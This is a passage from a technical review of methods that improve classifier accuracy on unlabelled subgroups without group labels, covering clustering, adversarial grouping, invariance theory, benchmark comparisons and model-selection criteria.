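They reasoned that if two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would do equally well on both. A group on which it does worse must therefore have at least somewhat different features, and a larger accuracy gap makes the groups easier to separate. They proved that if each group's features follow their own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the worst-group loss approaches the best achievable value at the same rate as it would if the groups were known.

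In practice, the clusters only partly match the true groups. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 95% of the waterbirds on land, but they could make up as little as 15% of that cluster. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% when training used the true groups. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to only 52.4%. Clustering features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection brought GEORGE to 86.0% on CelebA, as good as with the true groups, but made it worse on Waterbirds.

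GEORGE also found a group that the researchers had not labelled. They trained it on photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch that made them easy to classify. In 60% of runs, it split the benign lesions without a patch into two clusters. In one cluster, 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with fewer than 7% in the other. The retrained model was hardly any better on the biopsied lesions, though, with an AUC of 0.881 instead of 0.872.

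Clustering is less reliable for very small groups. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard algorithms often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so they searched for finer clusters and filtered out the spurious ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested a tool that clusters maps of the image regions behind each decision. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were severely unbalanced. The clustering method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) can separate the minority from the majority only if the shortcut is strong enough, and it skips classes where the shortcut is too weak.

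*AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an adversary, training two networks in turn. One, the grouper, assigns the training examples to groups to make the loss of the worst groups as high as possible. The other learns the task and is trained to lower that loss. The grouper is a small network that uses an example's features, its label and the predictions of a model that was not trained on that example, so similar examples tend to end up in the same group. By contrast, the adversary in ordinary DRO chooses a separate weight for each example.

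On MultiNLI sentence pairs where words like "never" are misleading, AGRO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 82.3%, close to the 84.2% that Group DRO reached with labels for that shortcut. A second shortcut in MultiNLI is the overlap in wording between the two sentences. On pairs where overlap was misleading, AGRO raised accuracy from 45.5% to 51.8%, while Group DRO, which had no labels for this shortcut, lowered it to 43.1%. AGRO was less successful on blond men in CelebA, reaching 69.2% compared with 86.8% for Group DRO.

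The researchers also tested whether people could recognise AGRO's groups. Participants saw four members of a group and had to pick a fifth from two candidates. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One group consisted of contradictory sentence pairs containing antonyms, a shortcut the researchers had not specified.

### Why inputs and labels are not enough

Each of these methods replaces the missing list with an assumption about what hidden groups look like. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that invariant learning requires some assumption or extra information. In their first example, two different processes produce coloured digits, each in two equally large environments.

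| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that determines the label, apart from noise | Shape | Colour |
| How often shape matches the label | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| How often colour matches the label | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

Now suppose we combine the two environments and lose track of which image came from which. Under both processes, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, and whether one matches is unrelated to whether the other does. The images therefore divide up as follows:

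- Both features match the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- Only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- Only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- Neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

Both processes produce the same four shares, but the trustworthy feature is shape under process A and colour under process B. Collecting more images would only give us more precise estimates of the same four shares. With environment labels, the problem is easy, because we can see which feature's match rate changes from one environment to the other.

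EIIL depends so much on its reference model because either feature looks invariant when we split the images by the other. If we split them by whether colour matches the label, shape is right 75% of the time in both parts (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15). If we split them by whether shape matches, colour is right 85% of the time in both parts. EIIL therefore keeps whichever feature its reference model does not use.

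The theorem extends the example to any data from multiple environments with trustworthy and spurious features. For any such data, there is another process that produces the same distribution of inputs and labels, but makes at least one of the spurious features trustworthy. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels cannot distinguish the two processes, so it must fail on at least one of them.

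Lin and colleagues tested this by building both versions of the dataset. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels? | Test accuracy when shape is the cause | Test accuracy when colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
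| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Average-loss training on the true cause only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL relied on shape in both versions, while average-loss training relied mostly on colour. When colour was the cause, a developer who used EIIL as a precaution would have ended up with 17.8% accuracy instead of 80.1%. Only IRM, which was given environment labels, did well on both versions.

The theorem does not contradict the CVaR bound, which applies whichever feature is trustworthy. The test images for process A are equivalent to a reweighting of the training data in which no weight exceeds 0.9/0.15 = 6, so CVaR at a level of one sixth bounds the error on them. A model that uses only colour is wrong on 15% of the training images, so its CVaR at that level is 6 × 15% = 90%, which is exactly its error rate on the test images. The bound is also 90% under process B, even though colour is the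 right feature to use there.

### Does a bias towards simple shortcuts help?

One reply to the theorem is that real data and real networks are not arbitrary. Nam and colleagues found that networks tend to learn an easy shortcut before the real task. If the easier feature is usually the shortcut, a reference model will usually identify the right feature to discard. Lin and colleagues agree that biases like this probably explain why earlier methods succeeded, but they object that the biases may not hold on a new dataset, and they want researchers to state them openly.

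Some theory now supports the first half of this reply. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, point out that Just Train Twice assumes networks learn shortcuts faster, and that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification. They studied a small network whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone. A third input matches the label in most cases, and the rest are noise.

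They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The same amount of data would be enough to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, but with the shortcut, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails. A network like this would be an ideal reference model for EIIL. However, the proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well.

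*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition for a simple linear model. If the shortcut matches the label in a share α of the examples, the model favours the shortcut when

strength of the shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of the true feature.

The shortcut has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the true feature at α = 95%, and at least twice as strong at α = 75%. Nobody knows either feature's strength when the shortcut is hidden. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the feature a network prefers also depends on the amount of training data, so a reference model that exposes a shortcut in a small dataset might not do so in a larger one.

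Lin and colleagues' simulations show that EIIL can lower accuracy when the shortcut is not dominant. When the true feature was right 80% of the time and the shortcut about 95%, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 7.6% to 59.4%. When the true feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut about 85%, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. The researchers suspect that in cases like the second, the reference model had learned both features.

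Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) reply to the theorem directly in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They prove that their method finds the trustworthy part of a graph, such as a diagram of a molecule, under two assumptions. First, the relation between each spurious feature and the label must change between at least two training environments. Second, the same feature, either the spurious or the trustworthy one, must be more strongly related to the label in every environment. They argue that this rules out the counterexample.

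However, both processes in the table above satisfy these assumptions. In each, the spurious feature's match rate changes, and colour matches the label more often than shape does in every environment. We therefore cannot use the two assumptions to decide which feature to trust. Chen and colleagues' method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to the shortcut, and the decision depends on that model, just as it depends on the reference model in EIIL.

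### What extra information can do

Lin and colleagues' own solution is to use information recorded alongside the data, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments using only this extra information. It chooses the division that makes the following penalty as large as possible, while the model learns features that make the average loss plus a multiple of the penalty as small as possible:

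sum over environments of (loss of the shared classifier − loss of a classifier fitted to that environment alone).

If a feature means different things in different environments, separate classifiers do better than a shared one, and the penalty is high. Lin and colleagues proved that, with some further assumptions, ZIN identifies the trustworthy features if two conditions hold:

1. Once we know the trustworthy features, the extra information tells us nothing more about the label.
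2. For every spurious feature, there is some way to divide the data by the extra information so that the feature's relation to the label changes.

They also showed that both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN leaves out a trustworthy feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. For example, the month a hospital took an X-ray might meet the first condition, but the patient's ward would not if doctors chose it based on the diagnosis.

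The first condition also rules out using the label to assign examples to environments. If we put all the patients with pneumonia in one environment and all the others in a second, no feature has the same relation to the label in both. EIIL violates this condition because it can assign each example individually, using its label.

In one test, the researchers trained models to predict relative house prices on homes built between 1900 and 1950, then tested them on homes built later. ZIN, which used the year of construction as its extra information, had a squared error of 0.48 in the worst test period, compared with 0.67 for average-loss training and 1.39 for EIIL. Giving EIIL the year of construction did not reduce its error.

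ZIN's accuracy depended on which extra information it was given. In another test, models had to recognise smiles in CelebA, where gender was a shortcut. ZIN did not have the gender labels. With one other facial attribute as extra information, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as average-loss training. With four attributes it was 63.5%, and with seven it was 67.3%. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. On satellite data from Africa, a continent missing from the training data, ZIN identified land cover more accurately when given location (66.1%) than when given climate (62.5%). The researchers explain that climate helps to predict land cover directly, which breaks the first condition.

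The second condition is the harder one to meet for an unforeseen failure, because it must hold for every spurious feature, including those nobody has thought of. A hospital can record the date, scanner and department for each X-ray, but if a shortcut works equally well across all of them, dividing the data by them will not reveal it. Chen and colleagues rightly object that the conditions cannot be verified without further assumptions.

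Even true environment labels may not be enough to separate trustworthy features from spurious ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use γ to measure how much the spurious features differ between environments. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the trustworthy features even with unlimited data. In one simplified setting, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. Data from two very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, then in some cases no efficient algorithm can find the trustworthy features even though the data contain enough information to identify them.

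### A guarantee that depends on an unmeasured distance

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gives a guarantee for inferred groups. The method first trains a network briefly on average loss, then averages the features of each class's examples to get a prototype for that class. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. If the network has learned to rely on the background, a waterbird in a forest resembles the landbird prototype and has a low margin.

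ProME then splits the training data at the median margin and treats the two halves as environments. It continues training with IRM's penalty and a second penalty on the difference between the two halves' losses. Finally, it refits the last layer using validation data with group labels. The researchers proved that the low-margin half contains every example that goes against the shortcut, provided that the network has learned the shortcut clearly enough and such examples make up at most half of the data.

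For error rates, their guarantee comes to

error on the worst real group ≤ error on the worse half + ρ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the distance between each real group and the half closest to it. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. A low error on the inferred halves therefore carries over to the real groups only if each group is close to one of the halves. Wang and colleagues measured whether images that go against the shortcut were concentrated in the low-margin half, but did not estimate ρ.

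For Waterbirds, we can calculate a minimum for ρ from the group sizes. The low-margin half contains 2,398 of the 4,795 training images. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so they make up at most 2.3% of that half. They make up 100% of the real group, so ρ is at least the difference, 97.7%. The guarantee would therefore allow the model to misclassify nearly every waterbird on land, although its measured accuracy on the worst group was 93.1%.

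The same calculation works for any group. If a group makes up a share p of the data, it can make up at most 2p of either half, so ρ is at least 1 − 2p. The guarantee can keep the error below 50% only if every real group makes up more than a quarter of the data. A method that inferred smaller groups could match a rare group more closely, but measuring how closely would require examples of the real group.

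## How much do these methods gain on benchmarks?

Like ProME, most group-agnostic methods are supported more by measured accuracy than by guarantees. Comparisons are more informative when other researchers run many methods under the same conditions, because a method's inventors usually tune it and choose the datasets themselves.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues published SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings, kept the best and repeated the training with three random seeds.

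They describe each case by its class, which the model has to predict, and by attributes such as the background of a photograph. The test data can then differ from the training data in four basic ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute works as a shortcut in the training data but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer than others in the training data.
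- **Class imbalance:** some classes are much rarer than others in the training data.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes in the test data never occur in the training data.

A dataset can combine several of these. Waterbirds, for example, has the first three.

The results most relevant to unlisted cases come from experiments where the researchers withheld group labels from both the training and the validation data. Methods that need groups used the classes instead, and the researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy. The table compares six methods by their worst-group accuracy, averaged over the 12 datasets. The last three columns compare each method with average-loss training.

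| Method | Average | Datasets where it did better | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 59.9% | – | – | – |
| Learning from Failure | 52.9% | 2 of 12 | 5.9 (Waterbirds) | 28.0 (CheXpert) |
| CVaR | 57.8% | 5 of 12 | 8.5 (CheXpert) | 18.2 (MultiNLI) |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 7 of 12 | 18.7 (CheXpert) | 12.2 (CivilComments) |
| Class resampling | 64.3% | 8 of 12 | 32.6 (CheXpert) | 4.4 (NICO++) |
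| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 6 of 12 | 34.1 (CheXpert) | 2.6 (MultiNLI) |

On average, none of the three methods that rely on losses or errors (CVaR, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure) did noticeably better than average-loss training, and two did worse. Just Train Twice had almost the same average as average-loss training, but its results varied widely between datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 63.2% to 51.0% on CivilComments, a set of online comments. A developer who adopted it for an untested problem could not have known whether it would raise or lower worst-group accuracy.

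The averages are less certain because two of the datasets have conflicting results. For average-loss training on MIMICNotes, a set of hospital notes, the main table gives a worst-group accuracy of 80.4%. The appendix gives 18.7% when the researchers could use group labels to pick the best model, which should have raised the figure. The results for CXRMultisite, a set of X-rays from more than one source, conflict in a similar way. Leaving out both datasets changes the comparison only slightly. Last-layer retraining still leads with 65.4%, while Just Train Twice drops to 57.9%, just below average-loss training at 58.8%.

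### How much comes from balancing the classes

Yang and colleagues could run 17 of the methods without group labels. The nine that averaged more than 61% all use class labels, to balance the classes or to protect the worst-performing one. The other eight averaged 60.1% or less. Much of the progress without group labels therefore comes from using class labels, which every training example has.

Balancing the classes can help a hidden group, but only if the group belongs to a rare class. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a hidden group of them makes up 1% of all patients. If each class gets half of the weight, the hidden group's share of the weight rises from 1% to 5%. If the group is among the healthy patients instead, its share falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

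Blond men in CelebA are in the first situation, because blond people are the rarer class. Class resampling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. Resampling the groups, which requires group labels, reached 87.4%.

On Waterbirds, class resampling added only 0.9 points. Balancing the classes raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, but lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. Within each class, the background still matches the type of bird in 95% of the images, so a model can still use it as a shortcut.

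Last-layer retraining scored much higher there, at 89.0%. This probably overstates how well it works without group labels, because the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced.

The average gain from last-layer retraining also comes mostly from a few datasets, with CheXpert, Waterbirds and CelebA accounting for about 92% of it. On half of the 12 datasets, the method did slightly worse than average-loss training, and the median difference was only half a point.

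Another experiment helps explain this pattern. Yang and colleagues trained the part of the network that computes features separately from the final classifier, and used balanced data for one part at a time. Balancing the data for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. Where the main problem was attribute imbalance, balancing the classifier's data made no difference, but balancing the data for the features added 1.1 points. Neither helped when the attributes were new.

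This supports the hypothesis behind last-layer retraining, but only for shortcuts and class imbalance. If an attribute is rare, the network may not have learned the right features, and retraining the last layer cannot add them. Many unforeseen cases probably involve rare attributes.

### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

A method's score can also depend on flaws in the benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed three tests that a benchmark for shortcuts should pass:

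1. **Failure of ordinary training:** a model trained on average loss should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do.

For the third test, they needed a way to decide which benchmarks are similar. They trained one model on average loss and another with more weight on smaller groups, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

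K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the average-loss model).

A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI. A valid benchmark's results should agree most closely with those of benchmarks with a similar K.

ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on the backgrounds of photographs, failed all three tests. Its groups had almost the same accuracy under ordinary training, with a standard deviation across groups of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI passed the first two tests but failed the third. Bell and colleagues point out that its creators designed it for a different purpose. A gain on MultiNLI is therefore weak evidence that a method will overcome shortcuts in other datasets.

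Waterbirds and Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds, did best on the third test. But the two datasets are so alike that each probably raised the other's score, because a benchmark scores higher on this test when it agrees with others that have a similar K.

Bell and colleagues also found that the best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six kinds of surroundings. It scored 91.0% on Waterbirds and 23.7% on NICO++ in the part of SubpopBench where the researchers had group labels. Without group labels, it was the best method on both datasets, scoring 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++.

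One likely reason is that NICO++ has 360 possible groups, some with no training images. Balancing so many groups leaves very little data for training the last layer, less than balancing the 60 classes does. More detailed group labels can therefore make a method worse if the groups are too small.

The NICO++ scores may not be very reliable. Several methods scored exactly 25.0%, 33.3% or 40.0% with no variation between runs, which suggests that the worst group often has only a few test images. If each group had five images, a model that is right 85% of the time in every group would get two or fewer right in about one group out of 38. With hundreds of groups, the lowest score can be largely due to chance.

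Bell and colleagues suggest that developers with a new dataset calculate its K and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The advantage is small, and developers who don't know the groups can't calculate K because it requires group labels.

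### Newer results on the standard datasets

Reported scores have kept rising since then. Wang and colleagues found that ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Both methods use group labels in the validation data to fit the last layer, so these scores don't measure what is possible when nobody knows the groups.

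About three quarters of ProME's lead comes from CivilComments, where it scored 78.7% and GSR scored 71.7%. On Waterbirds, the difference was 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues took the scores for earlier methods from published papers instead of rerunning them, so differences in training or tuning may explain some of the lead.

Controlled tests by ProME's developers on Waterbirds suggest that the method's inferred environments contributed little to its final score. The developers compared four versions of the first stage of training, including one without the invariance penalty and one that divided the examples by loss instead of by margin. Before they refitted the last layer, worst-group accuracy ranged from 68.95% to 81.15% across the four versions. Afterwards, it ranged from 90.34% to 91.59%. The standard version then scored lowest, although the differences were within the variation between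 runs.

The choice of data for fitting the last layer mattered far more. Wang and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 73.80% on Waterbirds when they fitted the layer to group-balanced training data, and 92.48% when they used group-balanced validation data. The network had already trained on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so those images were of limited use for correcting it. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than two percentage points.

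Published scores can also be much higher than those from a common test. Just Train Twice averages 79.0% in the figures Wang and colleagues collected for the three datasets, about 20 points more than average-loss training, at 59.1%. In SubpopBench's tests without group labels, it averaged 6.5 points less than average-loss training on the same datasets.

The published results used group labels in the validation data to choose settings, but this explains only part of the difference. Even when Yang and colleagues used group labels in the test data to pick the best model, the gain was only 3.6 points. Just Train Twice has several settings that depend on one another, and a search over 16 random combinations may have missed the good ones. SubpopBench would then understate how well the method can work, but a developer with an unfamiliar dataset and limited time might miss the good settings too.

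### Large pretrained models

Most early papers used networks that are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a model already trained on a very large dataset, and this pretraining can affect accuracy on rare groups more than the choice of robust method. Yang and colleagues tested one image network, ViT-B, with different pretraining data. The table shows worst-group accuracy without group labels.

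| Pretraining images | Waterbirds, average-loss training | Waterbirds, last-layer retraining | CheXpert, average-loss training | CheXpert, last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (ImageNet-1K) | 49.4% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 71.5% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21K) | 69.9% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
| 3.6 billion (Instagram) | 82.7% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 71.3% |

On Waterbirds, the gain from last-layer retraining shrank from 31.8 points to 5.9 as the pretraining data grew. With the Instagram data, ordinary training did slightly better than Just Train Twice, which scored 81.2%. On X-rays, which look very different from everyday photographs, pretraining helped less, and last-layer retraining still added nearly 19 points.

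Factors other than the amount of data also mattered. After pretraining on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, the same network reached only 45.2% on Waterbirds with ordinary training.

Pretraining has not solved the problem for data in tables either. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. To predict something about a row in a new table, such as whether a customer will default, it uses other rows with known answers as context. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, on five common datasets. TabPFN's worst-group accuracy averaged 47.94%, only about three points higher than that of a small network trained from scratch.

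Their method infers groups by clustering, as GEORGE does, but uses TabPFN's features. It changes only 8,320 of TabPFN's 53 million parameters. These 8,320 control how much weight each labelled row gets in a prediction. In a simulation with two common groups and two rare ones, rows from the same group typically got only 23% of the weight in TabPFN's prediction for a rare case before adaptation, and 56% after.

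The table compares average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets and on a larger dataset about income in three US states. Kim and colleagues copied the scores for CVaR and Just Train Twice from an earlier paper, which did not use TabPFN.

| Method | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, different state |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 45.62% | 66.38% | 60.89% |
| Just Train Twice | 47.16% | 62.28% | 58.97% |
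| GEORGE (clustering) | 62.89% | 64.68% | 62.86% |
| TabPFN, not adapted | 47.94% | 66.80% | 64.17% |
| TabPFN, adapted with estimated groups | 72.57% | 71.06% | 68.32% |
| TabPFN, adapted with true groups | 73.66% | 77.24% | 76.88% |

On the five datasets, the estimated groups worked almost as well as the true ones. Simple class balancing would not explain the whole gain, since fine-tuning TabPFN with equal weight on each class reached only 48.35%. Adapting four other tabular models, which started at between 47.7% and 49.3%, added between 15.0 and 22.2 points.

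The results on the income data are less encouraging. Using true groups gave results about six points better than using estimated groups within a state, and more than eight points better when the model had to predict for a different state. For Massachusetts, adaptation with estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.02% to 70.93%. For one of the tests across states where accuracy also fell, Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimated groups may not have matched the groups in the evaluation.

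The close match on the five datasets may be partly due to how the researchers defined the test groups. They paired one yes-or-no attribute at a time with a yes-or-no label, which gives two groups per class. Their procedure for choosing the number of clusters also produced two per class every time. It didn't use group labels, but worst-group accuracy fell from 72.57% to 61.39% when they set the number to eight per class instead. In real data, a hidden group might not be one of just two in its class.

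### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower precision, which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. On CelebA, Group DRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%. But only 61.5% of the people it classified as blond were blond, compared with 76.4% for average-loss training.

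The trade-off was much larger for the hospital notes, which models used to predict whether a patient would die. According to the appendix, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 18.7% to 72.6%, but precision fell from 63.1% to 25.7%, so about three out of four predicted deaths were false alarms. That might be acceptable if each alarm only leads to a quick check, but staff may stop responding if most alarms are false. The model's probabilities also became less trustworthy, as the average gap between predicted and actual rates rose from 2 to 22 percentage points.

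A more basic limit is that the tests cover only groups that someone has named. A model with 93.1% accuracy on each named group can still be wrong about every member of an unnamed group, if that group makes up no more than 6.9% of each named group. In the earlier MultiNLI experiment, researchers who had labelled only the first shortcut would have seen Group DRO's gain on that shortcut but missed its loss on the second.

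Worst-group accuracy can also understate a method's benefit, because it counts only the groups on the evaluator's list. When adaptation lowered TabPFN's score in Massachusetts, it may have helped people in groups that the researchers did not evaluate.

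## Can these methods be tuned without group labels?

Researchers use worst-group accuracy to choose a method's settings as well as to score the result. With Just Train Twice, for example, a developer must choose how long to train the first model, how much extra weight to give the examples it gets wrong, how strongly to regularise and when to stop training the second model. Developers usually train many versions, measure each one's worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data, and keep the best.

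Somebody therefore has to name the groups, even if the training algorithm never uses their labels. The settings that work best for the named groups may not suit a group that nobody named.

### How much depends on the settings

Liu and colleagues also tuned three group-agnostic methods, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and CVaR, for average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. All three methods did worse than average-loss training tuned for worst-group accuracy, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

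Giving errors extra weight usually lowers average accuracy, so a developer who tunes for average accuracy tends to end up close to ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning also led to weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which example weights have the least effect.

The point at which training stops can alone make a large difference. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) report that earlier methods for finding groups reach 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds if the first model stops training at exactly the right time, and 68% if it does not stop early.

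Tuning needs few labels if the groups are known. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many. However, waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. A sample of 119 images has about 13 of them, while a sample with the training proportions would have one or two.

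Delzer and Bender kept the shortcut equally strong in their validation data, and found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. For example, suppose one version of a model is right on 60% of cases in a rare group and another is right on 80%, and the validation data contain only five such cases. If the two versions' errors are independent, the worse version will score at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time.

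### Which methods use group labels, and for what

The table shows how researchers used group labels in the main published results. They all also used these labels to measure worst-group accuracy on the test data.

| Method | Training the network | Fitting the final layer | Choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, SCER | Yes | No | Yes |
| POTER | Through a labelled reference set | No | Yes |
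| Deep feature reweighting, GSR, ProME | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, EIIL, automatic feature reweighting | No | No | Yes |
| XRM, evidential alignment | No | No | No |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which introduced deep feature reweighting, points out that methods that train without group labels still need them in the validation data for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) introduced SCER, which penalises a network for separating members of the same class by their background or other spurious attribute. In that paper, Park, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they compare depend on group information to choose the final model.

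Wang and colleagues likewise list what each method in their comparison uses labels for. They use validation group labels to fit ProME's last layer, set its regularisation and choose among versions of the network saved during training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 86.94% with a single saved version, and 89.31% or 89.87% when they could choose from several.

Published comparisons can also misreport which labels a method used. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists Learning from Failure as using no validation labels, with 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. These figures match those Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning on labelled groups.

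### Choosing by average accuracy

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much group labels help with tuning. They tested seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping point twice, once by worst-group accuracy on the validation data and once by average accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data, averaged over the four datasets.

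| Method | Group labels in training? | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

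Tuning by average accuracy lowered scores by between 10.4 and 24.4 points. Only class subsampling lost more than 20 points, though later papers often cite the overall result as a loss of that size. Just Train Twice lost 19.7 points and did worse than average-loss training.

Average-loss training with group labels only in the validation data (73.5%) beat all three methods that had labels only in the training data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for choosing a model. When both methods had validation labels, Just Train Twice beat average-loss training by only 0.6 points, so some of the gains reported for group-agnostic methods may come from careful tuning.

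### Choosing by worst-class accuracy

A developer without group labels still has class labels, and can choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues compared this criterion with others in SubpopBench. They used each model's validation results to find where each criterion would have stopped training, then compared the model's worst-group test accuracy at that point with the highest it reached at any point.

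Across six datasets, stopping at the highest average accuracy reduced performance by an average of 15.0 points, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced it by 1.8. On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, the reductions were 30.9 and 0.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that validation group labels may be unnecessary if the developer has a good stopping criterion.

This is useful for developers, because calculating worst-class accuracy requires nothing extra. But the comparison covers only when to stop training, and its six datasets do not include Waterbirds. The loss also varied, averaging 5.0 points on CelebA with a standard deviation of 6.3.

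Worst-class accuracy helps a hidden group only if failures in that group noticeably lower the accuracy of the worst class. Suppose a hospital's validation data contain 1,000 patients with a disease and 9,000 without it, and 50 of the patients with the disease belong to a group nobody has thought of. The hospital must choose between two models that each correctly classify 95% of the patients without the disease.

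| | Accuracy on the other 950 patients with the disease | Accuracy on the hidden group | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 20% | 88.4% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 87.6% |

Worst-class accuracy would lead the hospital to choose model A, even though that model misses 40 of the 50 patients in the hidden group and model B misses only 10. Model A finds 38 more of the other patients than model B does, which outweighs the 30 more it misses in the hidden group.

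If the hidden group were among the healthy patients, the model's errors on it might not affect the score. Getting all 50 wrong would lower accuracy on the healthy class by at most 0.6 points, to about 94.4%. The disease class would still have the lowest accuracy, so it would still determine the score.

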